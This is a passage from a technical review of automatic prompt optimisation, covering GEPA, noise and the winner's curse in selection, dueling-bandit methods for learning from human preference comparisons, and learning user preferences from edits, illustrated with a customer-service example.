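| HoVer: checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
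| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO, and used about a sixth as many runs. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA used most of its runs to check candidates, and only a small share produced the records that the language model read.

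Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which require searching for documents in several steps. Its lead averages 0.65 points on the other four tasks, including AIME, where GRPO was 6 points ahead. The original prompt for the second search in HotpotQA was one line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA rewrote it to explain that the first search usually finds only one of the relevant documents and that the new query should target what is missing. A paragraph is enough to explain this, but it's less obvious that a paragraph could make a model better at competition mathematics.

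The comparison between GEPA and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of changing text instead of weights, because GEPA also had written feedback and GRPO had only scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about such comparisons in general. It also describes another 2026 study in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO, but GRPO still did better on some tasks.

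Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested how much GEPA's diagnoses and pool of prompts contribute by running a search that has neither. The search shows a model a few random examples, asks for a prompt, scores it on 15 to 50 validation items and keeps the best one so far. On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, it matched GEPA's average score with 55% fewer runs, at a cost of $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA, but the simple search scored higher on tasks such as IFBench and PUPA. The comparison used a single random seed, and Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on HoVer after a small one had produced a weak result. Even so, proposing prompts and keeping the best one may account for much of what the more elaborate methods achieve.

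Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a stronger role for written feedback. They used GEPA to improve an agent built on GPT-5.4 that writes reports with citations. When the feedback named each aspect of citation quality separately, the improved prompts also worked on new topics. When one overall number replaced that feedback, the resulting prompts did worse on new topics than the original. They ran each version with only two seeds, but the result fits the idea behind GEPA. It also doesn't contradict Chen's result, because a search that draws new prompts from random examples doesn't depend on diagnosing errors, while GEPA does, and a single number gives it poor information for doing so.

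### Telling 70% from 75%

All these methods choose between contexts by comparing estimated scores. Suppose one prompt succeeds 70% of the time and another 75%. The number of independent trials that each prompt needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good prompts at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the difference if it's real. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975/0.0025, or about 1,250 trials per prompt. The company would need 2,500 replies, costing $50, to compare two prompts.

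(The earlier figure of 560 replies for telling 20% from 25% required only that the true difference be twice its standard error. A test of that size detects the difference about half the time. For 80% power, it would take about 1,090.)

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many trials. If each edit adds 1 point, confirming one edit would take about 33,000 trials per prompt, so in practice optimisers accept many edits that have no effect and some that do harm.

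### The best score is usually too high

Now suppose the company writes 100 prompts that all have a true success rate of 70%, and scores each on a separate sample of 50 messages. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 70% + 2.5 × 6.5%, or 86%. The company would report an improvement of 16 points even though all the prompts are equally good.

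Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The remedy is to score the winner again on data held out from the search. The luck that raised its first score doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the new data is 70%, with a standard error of 2 points for 500 new messages. The new score corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the choice of context. The held-out messages also work only once, because if the company tests ten winners on them and reports the best, they become another selection set.

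A noisy search is still useful if the prompts really differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for that part. Let h² be the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true differences between candidates. The winner's true lead over the average candidate is h² times its measured lead. If the true success rates of the 100 prompts had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the same as the measurement noise, h² would be one half. The winner's measured success rate would be about 93% and its true rate about 81%, which is 11 points better than the average prompt.

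Lumer and colleagues found that a prompt chosen by GEPA improved reward more on the validation tasks used to select it than on held-out tasks. The average reward rose from 0.67 to 0.87 on the 24 validation tasks, but from 0.70 to 0.78 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics. They concluded that most of this gap came from selecting on a small sample with a noisy judge. They had first suspected memorised answers, because nearly half of the prompt's words were facts copied from the training questions, but these facts earned no extra reward even on those questions. The held-out gain appeared with all three random seeds, although 147 of the 500 tasks got worse while 287 improved. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) recommends reporting such losses and gains separately, because an average hides them.

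### Using the same test items for every prompt

Both sums assumed that each prompt gets its own random messages. If two prompts answer the same messages, one that is difficult for both lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. Only the messages on which they disagree matter. Suppose the better prompt succeeds where the other fails on 10% of messages, and the reverse happens on 5%. The number of messages needed to detect the difference is then

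7.84 × (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²)/0.05², or about 460 instead of 1,250.

The saving depends on how strongly the two prompts' results agree. If the prompts succeeded and failed independently, they would disagree on 40% of messages and the formula would give 1,250 again. This would happen if every message had the same chance of a formal reply. When some messages nearly always get a formal reply and others hardly ever do, using the same messages for both prompts helps a lot.

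Sharing messages also reduces the winner's curse. An easy set of messages raises the scores of all 100 prompts together, so it doesn't help any one of them win. In the example with 10% and 5%, the correlation between the two prompts' results is about 0.63. If every pair of the 100 prompts had this correlation, the winner's expected excess would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.63), falling from 16 points to 10, and the winner would appear to succeed about 80% of the time. The company would still need held-out messages to learn that the true rate is 70%.

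Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, used this reasoning to check real searches. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt makes small edits to a page of instructions and keeps those that raise the score. For each search, they subtracted the original's score from the winner's on each shared item, removed the average gain, and flipped the signs at random to simulate candidates no better than the original. They simulated as many candidates as the search had compared and used the best one to estimate the gain that chance alone would produce. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash in points. The scoring measure differs from row to row.

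| Search | Candidates | Gain on selection items | Typical gain from chance | Change on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

Only the search whose gain was well above the chance level produced a clear improvement on new items. Two searches each gained 6 points on the selection items. One had tried 20 candidates on 50 items and the other 3 candidates on 100, and only the second search's gain carried over to new items. However, comparing a gain with the chance level isn't a sufficient check. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection items for HotpotQA but lost 3.2 on the held-out ones. Chance would hardly explain a gain that large if the scores varied as much as they did for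 DeepSeek.

To combine these ideas, the company could score 100 prompts on the same 50 messages, score the best ten on 500 new messages, and test the winner on another 500. That takes 10,500 replies and costs about $210. It should also keep all messages from one customer in the same set, for the same reason that Lumer and colleagues separated their tasks by topic. If the company can't spare enough messages for a separate test, it can split the ones it has many times, each time selecting a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a procedure of this kind and found errors of less than 0.1 percentage points. These methods deal only with random error, so using more replies won't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

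### Searches that bring no gain

Several studies from 2026 report searches that found nothing useful. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. In 49% of the 72 runs, the new prompt scored below the unoptimised baseline. Noise alone would put about half of the runs below the baseline if the searches had no effect, so this figure doesn't mean that half of them did damage. But on one task all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on that task beat the baseline, about 35 of the other 54 must have scored below it, which is well over half and suggests that some searches did real harm.

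Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on Claude Haiku 4.5 after publishing their hypotheses and tests. The score on the test set did not rise in 17 of 54 runs. Thirteen of these were on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the original prompt already scored 91%. Giummarra and colleagues use the term "headroom" for the gap between the current score and the best score any prompt could achieve. Nobody can measure headroom directly, but a high starting score and several failed searches are signs that little is left.

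On HotpotQA, how much prompt search can improve results depends on the model. Han and Kim's optimised prompts raised the share of exactly right answers from 19% to between 41% and 54%. Giummarra and colleagues found no improvement on either of their models, and with Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA chose the original prompt. A likely reason is that Han and Kim's successful prompts made the model reason before it answered, while the models in the other study already do this by default. The two studies also used different original prompts and scoring rules, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it's right, prompt search can't produce some of the gains on newer models that it did on older ones.

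GEPA raised both newer models' scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from giving complete answers in the required format, not from better mathematics. That improvement is still useful if a program reads the answers.

Results are less predictable for systems with several agents. *MAS-PromptBench* reports that GEPA improved single agents on all five tasks, but that its effects on groups of agents ranged from large gains to severe losses, depending on the task and how the agents were connected.

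### Moving a prompt to another model

A company that has paid for a search will want to keep the prompt when it changes models. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether prompts transfer by giving GPT-4.1 mini the ones that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. About half of that gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points. On LiveBench-Math it rose by only 1.1. The HotpotQA prompts may have transferred so well because advice about how to search for documents is useful to any model that doesn't already follow it.

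Later results are mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best chess prompt from each of seven models and tried it on others. Of 49 combinations, 31 improved, 16 got worse and 2 stayed the same. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped prompts between 11 models that were judging whether one statement follows from another, and found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. Most answers stayed the same whichever prompt the models received.

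Prompts that transfer to another model often help it less. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts developed for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) moved two kinds of prompts for separating overlapping conversations from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B. Both kinds had worked on Qwen, but on Gemma one generally beat the original prompt and the other mostly did worse.

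No method yet reliably predicts which prompts will transfer. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested whether a prompt that corrects one model's mistakes on programming tasks also helps other models that make the same mistakes, and found that shared failures only weakly predicted the gain. The company therefore has to test the old prompt on the new model, and it should include its original, unoptimised prompt in the same test. With 460 shared messages, the test costs about $18 at the price used so far, much less than a new search.

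## Searching when the objective shows only in a person's preferences

The searches so far needed a score for every reply. Suppose the company finds that its formality rule doesn't measure what the company cares about, and asks its customer-service manager to judge the replies instead. She can't give consistent marks out of ten, but she can read two replies to the same message and say which she prefers. Assume her taste is stable, so each context c has a fixed latent score s(c), the value she attaches to the replies it produces. The company never sees this score, so it has to find the context with the highest score using only her choices.

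### From scores to choices

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. For two contexts a and b, the chance that the manager prefers the reply from a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

This is the sigmoid function again, so the difference between the scores is the log-odds of the choice. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. In the model, the lower-scoring option can still be chosen, because replies vary between samples and a person who sees the same pair twice may choose differently.

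Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any of the choices. Choices can therefore show which context is best, but not whether it's good enough. They also can't express every objective. If the company wants 80% of replies to be formal, a manager who prefers the formal reply in each pair will push the search towards 100% formal replies.

If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, the model predicts that A will beat C in 88%. A 73% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1, so the difference between A and C is about 2. This prediction is easy to check by comparing A with C directly.

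### What a comparison costs

A choice carries little information when the scores are close. Suppose two prompts succeed on 80% and 70% of messages, and we use these rates as the latent scores, 0.80 and 0.70. The difference is 0.1, so the better prompt wins only 52.5% of comparisons. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, telling a win rate of p from 50% takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

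comparisons, which is about 3,100 for p = 0.525. The replies would cost about $125, but at half a minute per comparison the manager would need 26 hours. If the company could score each reply as a success or a failure, 290 replies from each prompt would do.

Real choices may be more informative than this, because people have no reason to choose as if accuracies were the right scale. Suppose the manager always prefers a successful reply to a failed one, and flips a coin when both succeed or both fail. The better prompt alone succeeds in 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, of pairs, and the worse one alone in 14%. The coin flips split the remaining 62% equally, so the better prompt wins 55% of comparisons, and the company needs about 780 comparisons. If the manager may answer "no difference" instead of flipping a coin, the company needs about 290.

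Showing her several replies from each prompt reduces the number of comparisons further. If she compares ten replies from each prompt and picks the set with more successes, she chooses the better prompt about 70% of the time. About 50 comparisons are then enough, though each one takes longer to read.

### APOHF

With 200 candidate prompts there are 19,900 pairs, and a program has to decide which to show the manager. Researchers call this a dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a program chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In each round it can pick the option that looks best so far or try one that might turn out better. In the dueling version, the program picks two options per round and learns only which one wins.

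Lin, Dai and colleagues apply this idea to prompts in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024), using a method called APOHF. The user supplies a few examples of the task or a first draft of the prompt, and a language model writes candidate prompts. In the main experiment, ChatGPT produced 200 candidates by guessing the instruction behind five examples at a time. An embedding model then turns each candidate into a single vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.

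Next, a small neural network learns to predict a candidate's latent score h(x) from its vector x. After every choice, APOHF trains this network again from scratch on all the choices so far, by minimising

−Σ log σ(h(winner) − h(loser)) + λ‖θ‖²,

where σ is the sigmoid function and θ the network's weights. The sum is small when the network gives a high probability to the choices the person really made. The second term keeps the weights small, so that the network doesn't read too much into a handful of choices.

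For the next pair, APOHF first takes the prompt with the highest predicted score. As its rival it takes the prompt with the highest value of

h(x) + ν × (uncertainty about the difference between x and the first prompt),

which is the rule from Bayesian optimisation again, with ν in place of κ. The person compares a reply from each, and the cycle starts again. When the comparisons run out, APOHF names the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has shown. A prompt's own record of wins would be a poor guide, because it may simply have met weak rivals.

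The uncertainty depends on which pairs the person has already compared. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, such as length and politeness. If every earlier pair differed only in politeness, by 1, the uncertainty about another such pair after n comparisons is 1/√(λ + n). With λ = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.2 after 24 comparisons, even if the person has never seen either of the new prompts. For a pair that differs only in length, by 1, the uncertainty is still 1, so the search favours a rival that differs from the leader in an untested way. APOHF does the same calculation but replaces the features with the network's gradients.

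*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that a closely related method works in the long run. If the network is wide enough, the error in any predicted score difference is very likely to stay below a multiple of this uncertainty plus a small remainder. The average shortfall of the chosen options then falls towards zero, as long as the options don't differ in too many independent ways. But the theorem assumes that all scores lie between −1 and 1, which means that no option wins more than 88% of its comparisons. It also requires a network whose width grows with the number of rounds. APOHF's network had two hidden layers of only 32 units, and its scores varied far more widely, so the theorem makes it plausible that APOHF works but doesn't guarantee it.

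Since the manager compares replies to a particular message, the program can also choose the message. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) choose the situation containing the pair of options whose difference is most uncertain. They proved that the worst shortfall in any situation then shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. Their experiments used only synthetic preferences. Their method learns the best option for each situation, so a company that wants one system prompt for all messages would have to adapt it.

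### Thirty tasks without a person

Lin and colleagues tested APOHF on 30 tasks, such as finding antonyms, sorting words and making sentences more formal. They compared it with random search, a dueling bandit that assumes a linear score, and double Thompson sampling, which here trains ten networks and picks prompts according to random draws from their predictions. Each method had 150 comparisons per task. On average, APOHF found consistently better instructions than the other three. On the task of naming the larger of two animals, the accuracy of APOHF's best instruction rose from 30% to 55% after 60 comparisons and to 100% after 120.

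The researchers simulated the person's choices in these tests. For each pair of prompts, they measured both accuracies on 20 validation items and drew a random choice with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. To keep the choices from being too noisy, they first rescaled the accuracies to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If the candidates' accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.20, the gap between 0.80 and 0.70 becomes 5. The better prompt then wins 99.3% of the time, and six comparisons are enough to identify it, instead of the 3,100 needed with unscaled accuracies. The researchers also reported the same accuracies they had used to simulate the choices as results, so selection bias will have inflated them.

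The simulated choices are more reliable than a real user's would be. They depended on each prompt's accuracy over 20 items, whereas a real user would see one reply from each prompt, and even a flawless user would favour the better prompt in only 55% of such pairs. With choices as reliable as the simulated ones, a much simpler search might also do well. It would keep the winner of each comparison and compare it with a new candidate, so 150 comparisons would cover 151 of the 200 candidates. Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

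In a related problem, choosing the best of 50 replies to a fixed question, APOHF's advantage grew as the noise decreased, and at the highest noise level all the methods performed about equally. On the same problem, APOHF did worse when it chose pairs at random or ignored uncertainty in choosing them (ν = 0).

### Do similar prompts have similar scores?

APOHF can work with fewer comparisons than candidates because its network models a prompt's latent score as a smooth function of the prompt's embedding. If a prompt that asks for formal language beats one that asks for a chatty tone, the predicted score also rises for other prompts whose embeddings are close to the winner's, including ones that nobody has compared.

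But the embedding model places prompts by their meaning, while the score depends on what the target model does with them. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's format could move a model's accuracy by 76 points, and we expect two formats of the same prompt to have very similar embeddings. Among the instructions that APOHF found, some with similar meanings had similar scores and others did not. For making sentences more formal, "rephrase the given sentences using formal language" scored 0.44, and a version that asked for a more formal or polite tone scored 0.47. For sorting words, "Please alphabetize the following list of words" scored 0.40, while an instruction to rearrange the words in alphabetical order and output the sorted list scored 0.85. That gap is about three times its standard error, even with only 20 items. If the first sorting instruction lost a comparison, the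 loss would wrongly lower the prediction for the second.

The 30 tasks don't show how much the embeddings contributed, because every method that used the simulated choices also used embeddings. The company can test this by recording which prompt the network predicts will win before each comparison that includes a new prompt, then counting how often the network was right. If it was right only about half the time, the embeddings aren't helping. The company should use sets of ten replies for this test, because with single replies even a network that always picked the better prompt would often be counted wrong.

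Another option is to embed the prompts' outputs. When Lin and colleagues applied APOHF to image generation, they gave the network embeddings of the images instead of the prompts. Two prompts then count as similar if their outputs are similar, which is closer to what the manager judges. The company would first have to generate replies from every candidate, but ten replies from each of 200 prompts cost $40.

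### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

The Prompt Duel Optimizer, which Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, keeps a separate tally of wins for each pair of prompts instead of using a latent score. It also replaces the person with a judge, on the grounds that human comparisons are impractical at scale. This helps only if the judge's choices match the ones the person would make.

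Without scores, the best candidate has to be defined through comparisons. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in more than half of their comparisons. One doesn't always exist, so the method looks for a Copeland winner, a candidate that beats the largest number of others. This criterion ignores margins, so a prompt that beats each of its 49 rivals in 51% of comparisons ranks above one that beats 48 of its rivals in 90% of comparisons and narrowly loses to the first.

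The optimizer chooses pairs using a version of double Thompson sampling. For each pair, it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible win rates that narrows as results come in. After three wins and one loss, the curve gives an 81% chance that the true win rate is above one half. After 30 wins and 10 losses, the chance is about 99.9%.

In each round, the program counts how many rivals each prompt would beat if its true win rates were near the top of their plausible range, and keeps the prompts with the highest count. For each of these, it draws a random win rate against every rival from the Beta curves, then picks the prompt that beats the most rivals in the draw. To pick a second prompt, it draws again for the rivals that the first hasn't clearly beaten, and takes the one with the highest drawn chance of beating the first. Prompts with poor records soon stop appearing, but those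 with short or mixed records are still picked occasionally because their draws sometimes come out high.

The program also creates new candidates by having a language model rewrite the leading prompts, for instance by changing the tone or adding examples. The main experiments had 30 rounds of 25 comparisons, and after rounds 10 and 20 the program replaced the ten weakest prompts with ten variants of the best three. Here too, Wu and colleagues assume smoothness, since rewriting helps only if variants of a good prompt are good fairly often. A wrong guess does less harm than in APOHF, because each variant still has to win its own comparisons. On 16 reasoning tasks, rewriting raised accuracy significantly on eight and changed it little on most of the others.

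Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct both to write the prompts and to judge them. Among methods that had no access to correct answers, theirs had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks. Its lead was large on a puzzle about who is lying (94.2% against 86.1% for the next best method), but some leads were tiny, such as 93.7% against 93.4%. On two tasks, the chosen prompt did worse than no prompt. On a separate set of search-engine questions, they had the judge choose among 50 fixed prompts, either by comparing replies in pairs or by scoring each reply from 1 to 5. Comparisons led to the better prompt in seven of eight cases, which supports the view that comparisons are more dependable than scores, at least for language models.

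### Unreliable judges

The optimizer did poorly on a task about geometric shapes, mainly because of its judge. When two prompts led to different answers, the judge picked the right one 89% of the time on a task about tracking objects, but only 59% of the time on the shapes. If a judge, human or model, is right with probability a and errs at random, a prompt's lead over 50% shrinks to 2a − 1 times its size, so the search needs 1/(2a − 1)² times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect judge. At 59%, that factor is 31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time on the shapes, which lowers the factor to 1.8.

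SPO is a method that compares two prompts, keeps the winner and immediately discards the loser. With the weaker judge, SPO reached 65.0% on the shapes and the optimizer reached 59.8%. The optimizer found better prompts than SPO across a range of budgets when Claude was the judge.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving less weight to doubtful verdicts. When both prompts led to the same answer, the judge had to compare their reasoning, which it did less reliably. Crediting the winner of such a comparison with 0.7 of a win and the loser with 0.3, instead of 1 and 0, generally helped the search find good prompts faster. A company could treat a manager's hesitant choices the same way.

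### Preferences that go round in circles

More comparisons can't fix preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three managers share the comparisons. From best to worst, one ranks the prompts A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each manager is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model would give all three prompts the same score and predict 50% for each pair, when the true figure is 67%. A single manager could also produce a cycle if she judges one pair by tone and the next by length.

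APOHF would keep searching for a best prompt that doesn't exist. Verma and colleagues' 2024 theorem covers some other formulas for turning scores into choices, but it requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Double Thompson sampling doesn't need this condition. In the example, it would treat A, B and C as joint winners and rule out any prompt that loses to all three. The company would then have to decide whose preferences count most.

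This tolerance requires more comparisons, because a result for one pair gives no information about any other. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, so 750 comparisons cover each pair about four times on average. With 200 candidates, the same 750 would cover less than 4% of the pairs. A company that expects cycles should therefore cut its list to a few promising prompts before it starts.

### Answers that arrive late

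All these methods use earlier answers to choose the next pair, but a busy manager may answer the next morning or not at all. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each answer arrives within a set waiting period with a known probability ρ, and that the program discards any later ones. The method counts a missing answer as a loss for the first prompt in the pair and multiplies that prompt's recorded wins by 1/ρ to compensate. If ρ is 0.8 and the first prompt wins 60% of the time, 100 comparisons produce on average 80 answers within the waiting period, 48 of them wins for that prompt. Multiplying 48 by 1.25 gives 60, the number of wins expected if every answer had arrived in time.

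Leaving out the missing answers would also work here, because 48 out of 80 is 60% too. It's slightly more precise, with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points instead of 6.2. The correction can bias the estimate if the manager takes longest over close calls. If two prompts were equally good and only half of the answers arrived in time, the correction would turn 25 wins out of 50 into an estimate of 31%.

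Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that their method did better than either leaving out the missing answers or filling them in with the model's own predictions. They tested it on 29 prompt tasks with 500 candidates each, simulating the preferences from accuracy as Lin and colleagues had done. They measured regret, the total amount by which the prompts chosen along the way fell short of the best one. One possible explanation is that counting unanswered comparisons against the first prompt in each pair, which is always the current favourite, pushes the search to try more alternatives. This could help even if the correction itself doesn't, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

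However the company handles missing answers, it can prepare a batch of 30 comparisons overnight for the manager to work through in the morning. The uncertainty about a pair depends on which pairs the program has shown, not on the manager's answers, so the program can update it as soon as it sends a pair out. This lets the program vary the comparisons within a batch instead of repeating versions of the same question.

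## Working towards an objective nobody has written down

So far the customer-service manager has had a fixed taste that the company couldn't read directly. Now suppose she can recognise a good reply but can't say what makes it good, and that reading replies changes her mind. In the first week she picks the more formal reply in every pair. In the third, after reading fifty formal replies refusing refunds, she decides she really wants customers to feel taken seriously, and she starts to choose warmer replies, some of them fairly casual.

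A fixed latent score gets easier to estimate with every comparison. When the objective changes, the early comparisons become misleading, and a search that learns from all the comparisons together fits an average of the old and new tastes. The company can check for this by showing the manager some of the early pairs again. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, someone with an 88% chance of choosing a particular reply from a pair will make the same choice twice 79% of the time. If the manager repeats her choice on 79 of 100 pairs shown again within a few days, but on only 55 of 100 shown again after a month, her taste has probably changed.

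An objective can also be incomplete even if it doesn't change. Nobody at the company thought to write "don't promise refunds we can't give" until the assistant promised such a refund.

### Steering by hand

The most direct solution is to leave the goal unwritten and let the manager steer the text as the model writes it. A program generates several continuations, and she picks one, edits it if necessary and generates again from there. If the text goes wrong, she returns to an earlier point and tries a different continuation. Loom, an interface built for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, displays these branches as a tree. In 2023, a group of AI safety researchers proposed working this way to speed up their own research, and called the approach cyborgism.

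Picking one of eight continuations supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and it supplies all 3 only if each is equally likely to be picked. If the person choosing picks the first continuation half the time and each of the other seven equally often the rest of the time, the average is 2.4 bits.

In terms of probability, 3 bits means that selection can make a continuation at most eight times as likely as it was before, because the continuation still has to turn up among the eight. If a continuation of the right kind has a probability of p, the chance that at least one of eight samples is of that kind is

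1 − (1 − p)⁸,

which is never more than 8p. If 20% of replies are formal, she can pick a formal one 83% of the time. If only one reply in a thousand has the quality she's looking for, she will find it in 0.8% of batches.

Choosing between continuations as a text is written can work better than choosing between complete texts. Suppose a text needs three ideas in a row, and the model has a 10% chance of producing each one. Only one complete text in a thousand will contain all three, so a person who generates 24 complete texts has a 2.4% chance of getting a good one. If she instead generates eight continuations at each step and picks the best, she still generates 24 pieces of text, but her chance of success is 57% at each step and 18% overall. This works only if she can recognise a good beginning before she has seen the end.

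Typing supplies information faster than selecting from a list. A typed word that the model gave a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits, while three selections from eight options each carry at most 9 bits in total. Selection is most useful when the user would recognise the right word but wouldn't have thought of it.

"Cyborgism" claimed that its approach keeps the person as the only source of goals, so nobody has to build an autonomous agent whose goals might be wrong. It also suggested that a base model offers more varied continuations than one trained to be an assistant, and that regular users develop a feel for how the model behaves. It acknowledged that most of its evidence was anecdotal. One of the researchers had used GPT-3 intensively for about six months and could steer a text almost anywhere without typing a word, but reported that this had helped alignment research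 mainly in indirect ways.

One reader of the proposal objected that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is still in control of the combined system. The arithmetic above partly supports this objection. If each token the model writes carries 2 bits of surprise on average, a 100-token continuation contains about 200 bits, and her choice determined three of them. A proponent replied that working out how to keep the human in control was the whole point. Another reader argued that the human would be the slowest part of the system, so AI agents working alone would overtake it. Some users also warned that they had lost sleep or become too immersed in what the model wrote. The proponent had found that seeing many continuations side by side helped, because it showed how arbitrary each one was.

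Whoever steers the model also needs to know the subject. A story can take an odd turn and still work, but a false claim in a scientific paper is evidence that the paper is bad, and the model may continue it as a bad paper.

The support company's manager could write a dozen excellent replies this way, though if a service doesn't accept partly written replies, she would have to choose among whole ones. But she can't sit in on every conversation. The assistant can't use a goal that exists only in her head, but the company can keep a record of what she did.

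### Learning from corrections

A choice between two replies gives at most 1 bit of information about what the manager wants. If she instead edits a draft, replacing "no worries!" with "please contact us again if the problem returns", she also shows what she would have preferred. People who use a writing assistant already make such edits for their own purposes.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that turns a user's corrections into text for the context. For each new document, CIPHER searches its history for up to five earlier documents with similar embeddings. Each is stored with a description of what the user seemed to want, and a language model merges these descriptions into one, which goes into the context. The model then writes a draft, and the user corrects it. If the corrections are substantial,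 CIPHER prompts the language model to infer the preference that best explains them, and stores the result. If the user changed almost nothing, it stores the description it just used. The model's weights never change, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

In the tests, GPT-4 summarised documents from five kinds of source and wrote emails from four kinds of notes, over 200 rounds for each task. GPT-4 also played the user, who had a different preference for each source, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles. CIPHER wasn't given the source of a document. The user first checked each draft against the preference and edited it only if it didn't comply. The table gives the total edit distance, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the drafts into the corrected versions.

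| What the model had to go on | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past drafts with their corrections | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Using a single description for every document made the summaries worse than using none, because a style that suits one kind of document can be badly wrong for another. The company should expect the same result if its manager wants warm refusals and brief delivery updates.

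Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. These are the best results from four versions, and the worst version achieved 22% and 59%. Even the best results left four to five times as much editing as knowing the true preference did.

The researchers also ran two small checks with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to those based on past corrections in 11 of them (73%). Random choices would favor CIPHER in at least 11 pairs about 6% of the time. Three other people edited 20 summaries, but the researchers told them which preference to edit towards.

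The simulated user in these experiments followed a fixed description that the researchers had written, so the objective was hidden from the model but not unwritten. Gao and colleagues point out that users may be unaware of some of their preferences and may change them over time. The results are evidence that a model can recover a hidden objective from corrections, but they don't show what happens when the objective changes. The model could then keep using a description from the first week long after the manager has abandoned it.

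### Do people edit like simulated users?

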